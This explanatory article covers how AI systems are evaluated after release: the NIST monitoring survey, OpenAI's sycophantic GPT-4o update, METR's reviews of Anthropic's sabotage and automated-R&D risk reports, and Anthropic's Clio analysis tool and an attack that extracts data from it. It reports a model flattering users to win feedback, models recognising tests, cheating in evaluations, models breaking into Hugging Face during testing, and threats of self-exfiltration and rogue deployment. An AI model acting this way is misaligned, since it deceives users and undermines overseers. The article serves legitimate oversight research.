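# Evaluating AI systems after release, and the role of evaluators

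## What is post-deployment evaluation, and why is testing before release not enough?

Post-deployment evaluation is any assessment of an AI system's behaviour or effects after people have put it into use. Testing done before then is called pre-deployment evaluation. AI companies do most of their safety testing before release, in controlled conditions. They run a new model through prepared questions and tasks, ask specialists to try to break it, and report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a major release. After release, evaluators can also read samples of production traffic (the real requests and conversations that a system handles), collect complaints, watch people work with the system, or investigate something that went wrong.

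Monitoring is post-deployment evaluation that is repeated or continuous. A hospital that compares one month of AI-written notes with recordings of the consultations has evaluated a deployed system. If it repeats the comparison every month by the same method, it is monitoring the system and can see whether the notes are getting worse.

### Models, systems and the people who test them

An AI system consists of a trained model and the product built around it, including standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, access to documents, and sometimes tools that let it act on its own as an "agent". *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes how the same weakness can cause different errors in different products. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. A customer-service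 chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may send the wrong refund and then claim to have sent the right one. Testing the model alone would not show which of these errors a shop should expect.

The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or organisation. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A bank that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model is only a deployer. It may know a lot about its customers' conversations but very little about how OpenAI trained the model.

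Either company can act as a first-party evaluator by assessing its own product. Third-party evaluators, such as research nonprofits, government institutes and university groups, are independent of the developer. Some third parties work inside the developer as embedded evaluators, with access to its internal systems and staff.

People often confuse three questions that need different evidence: how a model behaves in tests, how it behaves in use, and how its use affects people and organisations. In the earlier hospital example, the model behind the note-writing tool might do well on multiple-choice medical questions but still write poor notes of real consultations. Or the notes might be good, but doctors might spend the time they saved checking every line. Evaluators can't tell from the notes alone how the tool affected doctors' hours or patients' care, because those are outcomes of using the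 tool and the notes are only its output.

### The NIST survey of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The team started in April 2025 with 23 papers and used them to draft a list of monitoring categories, partly by hand and partly by asking three language models to sort the abstracts. CAISI then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 invited specialists from outside government, and the third had 157 participants through the NIST AI Consortium. An appendix puts total attendance at over 250, which is more than the sum of these figures, and the acknowledgements thank about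 200 outside experts. The hosts took notes but made no recordings. Two reviewers sorted by theme the participants' statements and excerpts from a reading list that had grown to 87 papers, none later than June 2025.

The result is a list of what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't show how common each difficulty is, and its evidence is much older than its publication date. About 39 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as third-party evaluators, who stand to benefit from more demand for evaluation.

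The survey defines its terms broadly. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", so a trial with a small fraction of real users counts. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement, continuous or not, so one-off studies count too. But Rao and colleagues cover only the system and the components that interact with it directly, not economic trends, society-wide indicators or the spread of AI. Their sixth category does include some of these wider topics, on the grounds that a system can have properties with wide effects.

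The table gives the six categories, with examples of what each might mean for a shop that runs a refund chatbot.

| Category | Question | Example for a refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refund decisions that match the shop's policy, month by month |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages during a holiday sale |
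| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand that they are talking to software and know how to reach a person |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to talk the chatbot into refunding goods that nobody bought |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Checks of its replies against consumer law and the model developer's usage policy |
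| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether the chatbot turns down valid claims from one group of customers more often than from others |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They found that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share, and they suggest that research may have neglected human factors. The difference may also partly reflect how the organisers selected their sources, since they chose the guests at two of the three workshops and found many of the papers by following citations.

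The first barrier the survey lists is the lack of agreed methods. One attendee remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Even a company that knows what it wants to measure often doesn't know which of its system's replies were correct, because nobody has checked them and checking is slow and expensive. Reporting is similarly unsettled. A flaw report describes a reproducible defect in a system, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet, while an incident is an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its authorisation. Attendees were unsure where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole, and each public incident database applies its own criteria.

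Another problem is poor visibility, much of it because one company develops a model and another deploys it. A developer does not learn how a customer's users treat its model unless the customer monitors this and reports back. The relevant logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, or may be covered by privacy promises to business clients. Employees also use AI services through personal accounts that their employers never see. Visibility is even worse for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. There may be no central party able to monitor their use, and the developer cannot recall a bad version.

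Evaluating AI systems after release is difficult partly because vendors add features before their customers have worked out how to monitor the old ones, and human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of output. Many organisations therefore use an AI judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs, for example as violating a rule or not. These judges also need checking, as Singapore AISI warns that they can give different verdicts on different runs and may share the biases of the system under test.

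The last two barriers, incentives and cost, have little to do with technique. According to attendees, customers see no reason to pay extra for monitoring unless someone persuades them, and companies have little to gain from reporting their own incidents. Monitoring also takes computing power and specialist staff, especially for agents that carry out long tasks. One attendee complained that organisations can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects. Better tools would lower some of these costs but would not give companies a reason to publish what they find.

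### Why test results do not settle behaviour in use

Evaluation after release faces many obstacles, but there are four main reasons to doubt that better tests before release could replace it.

Test questions differ from what users type. People phrase things badly, leave out what they take for granted, paste in half a document, and return to the same conversation days later. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to vary prompt formats and user types, include both innocent and malicious requests, and compare artificial test data with logs from real users. Those logs are the best check on whether a test was realistic, but a company with a new kind of product usually has none until after it has made the release decision that the test was meant to inform.

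Most AI systems can also respond differently to exactly the same input, so one good answer to a test question is only a sample of the answers the system could give. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. (The share of conversations, users or tasks in which a behaviour occurs is its prevalence.) A test with 5,000 perfectly realistic conversations has only about a 5% chance of producing even one example, since 1 − 0.99999^5000 ≈ 0.049. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, puts the number of people who used ChatGPT each week at 500 million. If that many people each had one conversation a week with our chatbot, it would give dangerous advice about 5,000 times a week. Apart from OpenAI's figure, these numbers are invented, but a large service does handle far more interactions than any test team can run.

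The system and its users also change after release. Researchers use the word "drift" for change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or measured performance. Developers cause some of this drift by updating their models. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch, and each was in effect a somewhat different model under the same name. Deployers connect their systems to new tools and documents, and users find new purposes for them. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen to the same extent a year before. Because of such changes, the results of an accurate pre-release test can be out of date six months later, even if nobody made a mistake.

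The fourth reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Rao and colleagues note that models have sometimes detected an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use. This is only a suspicion, because a model may recognise a test and still answer as it otherwise would. Researchers need to measure how often models recognise tests and how often their behaviour changes when they do. If behaviour does change, adding more questions of the same artificial kind won't fix the problem, because the model can recognise those too. A larger sample does help with rare failures.

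Real traffic has an advantage here because it comes from real users and has none of the telltale signs of an invented scenario. But it does not fully solve the problem. Rao and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has warned that a system that knows it is being monitored could also change its behaviour and give its overseers a false picture.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

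In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and its account is unusually frank about what each test showed.

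The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made several other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their votes probably made the model more sycophantic.

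Before the launch OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's everyday behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts without live users, generally looked good. None of the evaluations in the launch process tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a trial that gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
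- Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process yet. Some testers felt vaguely uneasy, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the quantitative results were good. It later called that the wrong decision.

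The trial with users gave a misleading result even though it tested the model under real conditions. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same sort of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so the model was likely to score well. OpenAI also wrote in its first account that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy flattery at first but find it tiresome, or be harmed by it, after a month.

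The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Over the next two days OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, after the faulty update had been in full use for roughly three days, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

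The monitoring was fast, and being able to reverse the change mattered as much as noticing it. A developer that had released the same model with open weights could have published a corrected version, but could not have withdrawn the first one. OpenAI's two accounts describe the model's behaviour in use fairly well, though neither gives the share of conversations that the fault affected. They include almost nothing about outcomes, and neither reports what happened to people who acted on what the model told them that weekend.

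A decent sycophancy test before launch might well have caught the problem, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. But a company's tests can find a fault only after the company has thought of it and taken it seriously enough to measure it. OpenAI had thought of sycophancy but had not yet made testing for it part of its launch process. User complaints may be the first sign of faults that nobody has thought of.

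### Risk before public release

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses AI systems for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, has objected to the assumption behind all of this, that a model's risks begin with its public release. The subtitle of its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risks. A developer may have a powerful model running on its own computers, and doing real work for its staff, well before any customer can use it.

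METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, describes several dangers that can arise without a public release. Criminals or foreign spies could steal a model, a rogue employee could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable system might copy itself out of the company's control. The later a developer learns that a model has an unexpected dangerous capability, the longer the model may go without proper security. A test in the last weeks before launch doesn't address the risks in the months before it. METR therefore asked the government to consider mandatory reporting of the largest training runs and outside oversight of developers' safety plans above some threshold of scale.

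This point matters most for systems that help build other AI systems. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it singled out two threats that "can occur before a model is publicly deployed": the automation of AI research, and a system that acquires resources and keeps itself running without human help. Both could begin inside a company's own data centre. Even testing can do damage outside the laboratory. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing in July 2026.

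If METR is right, and the case seems strong for these particular risks, evaluation has to follow a model from the time it can first do harm, which is its first real use inside or outside the company. The NIST definition can cover this, since "partial working operation" need not involve the public. The natural unit of assessment also becomes the company instead of the single model, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of release dates.

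Testing before release is still worthwhile despite this objection, and METR still does it. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, both in partnership with their developers. The objection doesn't weaken the case for evaluation after release either. Internal use can show what a model does with a company's code and computers, but an AI company's staff are a small and unrepresentative group. One workshop attendee quoted by Rao and colleagues wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors, offices or people in elder care, because the stakes depend on who the users are. A developer cannot learn how such people will use a product, or how it will affect them, by watching its own engineers.

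## How much evaluation continues after release, and who does it?

Nobody keeps a complete record of evaluations of AI systems after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, is the first large count of the published ones. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 183 sources that appeared later, including papers, websites and public leaderboards. Third parties alone produced 152 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 13. In the other 18, developers tested rival models alongside their own.

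Reuel and colleagues searched these documents for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups or languages, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each subject from 0 to 3 for detail. A developer got 0 if it never mentioned toxic output, for example, 1 if it said only that it checks for it, 2 if it named a benchmark and gave the model's score, and 3 if it explained the method well enough for a reader to understand or reproduce the result. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring, and when two of them independently scored the same item, they gave the same score 85% of the time.

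### Developers' own evaluations

Developers appear to do very little evaluation after releasing a model, according to figures from Reuel and colleagues. Of the instances of developers' own evaluation, 1,302 (87%) were in release reports and 191 (13%) came later. An instance is one subject in one report on one model.

But 1,302 is 186 reports multiplied by seven subjects, so it includes every subject that a developer left out. According to the paper's table of missing entries, developers reported something in only 429 of those cases. The later instances should contain few blanks, because the researchers found them by searching for results. If all 191 contain something, about 31% of what developers published came after release (191 out of 620). Another of the paper's tables implies 220 later instances, which would make the share 34%, so both estimates are closer to a third than to an eighth.

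The later reports tended to be more thorough, but some came very late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, and its fairness results appeared a year and a half later. Information about the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large appeared between about six months and a year and a half after release. Many customers would have chosen a model by then. Reuel and colleagues call these findings preliminary because they had so few later reports to study.

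Developers also report less on some subjects at release than they used to. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias has declined less steadily. Its average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the third.

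The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, and some gave candid reasons. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the figures on environmental impact, which developers evidently knew how to report a few years earlier.

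### What outsiders cover

Outside evaluators concentrate on what they can test themselves. For each subject, the table shows how many of the 186 release reports contained anything on it and how many instances of third-party evaluation Reuel and colleagues found.

| Subject | Release reports with any information | Third-party instances |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 93 | 1,388 |
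| Unequal performance | 65 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 0 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since a single leaderboard that ranks 40 models adds 40 instances. The mix of topics in the right-hand column is more informative. Half of all third-party instances concern sensitive content, which anyone can study by prompting a model and reading the replies. No outsider published anything on labour, because only the developer knows whom it hired to label its data and what it paid them. Outsiders can estimate energy use, but one interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose a data centre's postcode, which outsiders need to calculate its emissions.

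Third-party evaluations also scored much higher for detail, averaging 2.64 against 0.77 for developers. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers built the collection. A release report gets a zero for each subject it omits, whereas an outside paper on bias is included only because it evaluates bias, and it loses no marks for ignoring privacy. Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the developer, its country and the year, and the gap remained for every subject except labour. But the regression can't correct for the difference in how documents were selected. Outsiders probably do explain their methods better, but by less than the averages suggest.

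These counts reflect only published evaluations, so a company that tested a model for bias every week and published nothing would score the same as one that never tested for it. The scores measure how fully an evaluation is described, so a badly designed test with good documentation can get a 3. The study also covers only general-purpose models considered apart from any product. Most of the later sources are therefore tests that somebody happened to run after release, and they provide little evidence about how the models behave with real users or what happens to those users. The study excludes evaluations by deployers, such as a bank's checks on its own assistant.

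### From private pilots to published reviews

Reuel and colleagues' figures also exclude reports that specialist evaluators produce in cooperation with developers, because these mainly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. METR does much of this work, and its role has changed considerably since 2023.

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people mistook its tests of these models for audits. In 2024 METR corrected them, describing the tests as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or as research collaborations. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would influence a release.

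OpenAI also limited the team's access. It provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let the team fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the final version had improvements relevant to the limits the team had found, including better problem-solving. A reliable judgement would have required further experiments on the released version.

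METR later began publishing summaries of its pre-release tests and asked developers for more background. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for the GPT-5 evaluation. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An AI system also checked GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR concluded that this was unlikely, although the same review found many cases of cheating.

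A test like this measures what a model can do, and a company can reasonably treat it as finished once the model is released. METR's more recent reviews instead assess the developer's written argument that its models are safe enough. That argument depends on the company's security, how it monitors its own use of the models, and whether its staff have interpreted the evidence properly, so it can become wrong after release even if the model stays the same.

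### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first risk report, a written argument about the risks of its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models already in use, as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its own safety policy. Anthropic has continued to publish risk reports periodically, and METR reviewed five of these reports, or sections of them, in just over a year.

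| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Agreed |
| 12 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 also poses a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| 8 May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development is very low | Agreed, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it |
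| 20 October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | Low risk, with doubts about the method |
| 5 November 2026 | The catastrophic risk from automated research and development was low for the company's models as of 15 July | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

"Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of the pilot report both with and without the planned public redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. Anthropic largely accepted the comments from METR and from its own internal reviewers, and noted improvements in an appendix.

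In March 2026 METR again read an unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). METR doubted that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of them as tests. METR also knew that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that they could have missed more.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". It wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. This post-deployment evidence is rather weak, because a few weeks is a short time and an incident can only count if somebody notices it and makes it public.

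Anthropic revised the report while METR was still reviewing it. METR received a new version on 3 March, reviewed that too, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. It recommended reading its review of the original. Publishing both reviews is a sensible way to show a reviewer's influence, because a developer that fixes its report before publication could otherwise appear never to have made the mistakes.

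The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR, which had access to additional non-public material and some from an earlier review, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and had found in its own earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had largely overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could automate research fully.

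METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6: its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It recommended larger surveys with more precise answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

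Anthropic again prepared changes, and METR again reviewed both versions. The changes did not alter METR's main criticism, and the summary of its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still describes the argument as inadequate. The case shows why a review needs to separate the conclusion from the argument for it. A headline such as "independent reviewer agrees that risk is very low" would have been accurate but would have left out the most useful finding, that the argument for that conclusion was inadequate.

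METR's two reviews in autumn 2026 covered sections of the same August report, but METR wrote them on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

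METR had far more information for its review of 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation that included interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on a benchmark index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. These estimates deserve the same caution that METR urged in May about such surveys.

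Under the new terms, described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

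METR at first had no right to disclose its findings, but within three years it gained the right to disclose that something was missing. Its access improved much more than the public's. Outsiders could not retrace METR's reasoning in November, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### Reports that follow the calendar

A system card comes out with a model, and the company has a strong commercial reason to finish it by launch day. A periodic risk report instead covers whatever models a company has on a chosen date, including old models still in use and new ones that only its staff can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has notes on unreleased models and on the dates that such reports cover. Its section on misalignment includes a review by Claude, though this is hardly an independent second opinion.

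Regular reporting also lets a company correct earlier judgements. A security blogger's guide to the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. A test at launch could not have shown how long this failure would last.

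METR applied the same idea across companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, using a single assessment window for four developers, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission. A common window also stops companies from choosing to be assessed when they would look best.

The disadvantage of reporting on fixed dates is that the reports go out of date. Anthropic's August report described the position on 15 July and appeared on 14 August, and METR's second review followed on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report described. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. A company could reduce this problem by also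 doing an assessment whenever it starts to use a much more capable model internally.

### Did the developer take the advice?

An evaluator's recommendations are more useful when others can learn what became of them. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. That October, METR published a summary of its recommendations on the gpt-oss "Preparedness" experiments, OpenAI's tests for severe risks. According to METR's *Updates*, the summary also covers OpenAI's follow-up.

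Publishing the advice and the developer's responses together is a simple form of tracking. Readers can see how the developer answered each point and judge whether its reasons for declining a suggestion were good. This was particularly valuable for open-weight models, since OpenAI could not take them back if a rejected suggestion turned out to be right.

METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports serve a similar purpose, because they show what a company changed in response to criticism. Both methods can miss slower changes, because they record changes to a document or a set of experiments at about the time of the advice, while many of METR's recommendations, such as running better staff surveys, take months to carry out. Someone has to check in a later report whether Anthropic improved its surveys, which is much easier when the same evaluator reviews the company regularly. The sequence of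 reviews from May to November 2026 is an early example, in which METR returned to the same kind of risk with far better evidence.

### Retests by government institutes

Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before release in cooperation with developers, and in 2026 it has also retested models after release or after an update.

A retest can be worthwhile even when the developer has not changed the model. Evaluators get better at drawing out a model's abilities, and people find new ways around its safeguards, so a result from launch day may understate what a determined user can do six months later. When the developer has updated the model, rerunning the old tasks shows whether the update made it more capable or weakened a safeguard. An institute that keeps its tasks and methods constant can also compare companies, whose own system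 cards may use different tests.

A retest, like any test, gives almost no information about ordinary use or its effects. Government institutes may be able to draw on classified expertise that universities lack, for example about weapons. But for any access beyond what every customer has, UK AISI relies largely on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

### Who stays engaged, for how long and by what right?

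Developers stay involved for as long as they run a service. They have the logs, can change the product, and decide what to publish beyond what the law requires. Evidence from Reuel and colleagues suggests that they publish little about social effects, and often late.

Academics and other independent researchers need no permission to test a model that anyone can download or pay to use. METR also tests models this way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Such work can continue as long as the model is available and someone is interested in it, and popular models tend to attract more interest. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders evaluated American models most, followed by Chinese ones, and models from elsewhere much less.

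Specialist evaluators see confidential evidence by invitation, usually for one report or a few weeks. METR spent 11 weeks on its autumn investigation of Anthropic, and embedded evaluators spent three weeks on each of two tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Government institutes return to a model when they have the staff and access. None of these arrangements gives an outsider the right to follow a model from release until retirement.

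## How do developers find failures in real use?

Developers have the best records of how their models behave in use, but far more than any team could read, and many are private. They therefore use AI models to do most of the reading. Published methods differ in detail and in the order of the middle steps, but the process generally goes like this:

1. The developer decides which conversations it may use. This depends on its privacy policy, its contracts with business customers, and each user's settings.
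2. It draws a sample. Picking replies at random gives more weight to long conversations, because they contain more replies, while picking conversations at random treats long and short ones equally. The choice affects how many slowly developing failures turn up.
3. It removes identifying data, often by replacing each conversation with a summary that leaves out names and other personal details.
4. AI judges label the conversations, for example by whether the model broke a rule and how badly.
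5. Software groups similar cases, so that a reviewer can see 200 examples of the same fault together.
6. People check the groups. A few authorised employees may also read some of the original conversations.
7. The developer decides what to do. It can fix the fault, restrict a feature or a user's account, or withdraw the faulty version.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude, without staff reading them. For each conversation in a sample, a small model answers questions such as "What task is the assistant asked to perform?" and leaves out private information. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the answers into clusters, sometimes thousands of them.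 A larger model reads some of the answers in each cluster, gives the cluster a title and a short description, and sorts the clusters into broader categories.

If 300 people asked Claude to help them appeal against parking fines, an analyst would see the size of the cluster and a title like "Help users contest parking fines", but not the conversations or anybody's number plate. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

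To validate Clio, reviewers manually checked its summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of conversations about worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, which matter most for safety. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of this drop to overlap between the categories and to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations, which made the test data worse. Invented conversations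 are probably also tidier than real ones. These tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how many of a model's failures it would find.

Anthropic has used Clio to find failures in its own safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster of similar conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in that cluster. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

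Clustering can also reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. The company does not automatically ban accounts for being in a cluster, since innocent users may be in it too.

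### Privacy and detail

In ordinary research runs, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises conversations and the model that describes clusters both leave out private information. The system also discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an AI auditor found private information in about 10% of the original texts, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, and it was correct on 98% of them.

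Because of these protections, if a model did something terrible in only three conversations, Clio would probably discard them or bury them in a larger cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users that employees have no access to raw conversations through Clio's analysis of general usage patterns, but that assurance doesn't cover these investigations.

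Protection against accidental leaks may also fail against a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false answers. The attack worked on a smaller share of conversations in larger datasets. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter access restrictions.

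The argument became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions use it for their own studies. A privacy audit of this pilot did not identify any users, and according to Anthropic, its staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover an attacker connected to the outside researchers, who would know a study's design and might be able to interfere with its data. Both results can be right because they concern different attackers. Some other systems have formal mathematical limits on what their output can reveal about any one person, but Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

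### Counting a known problem: disempowerment

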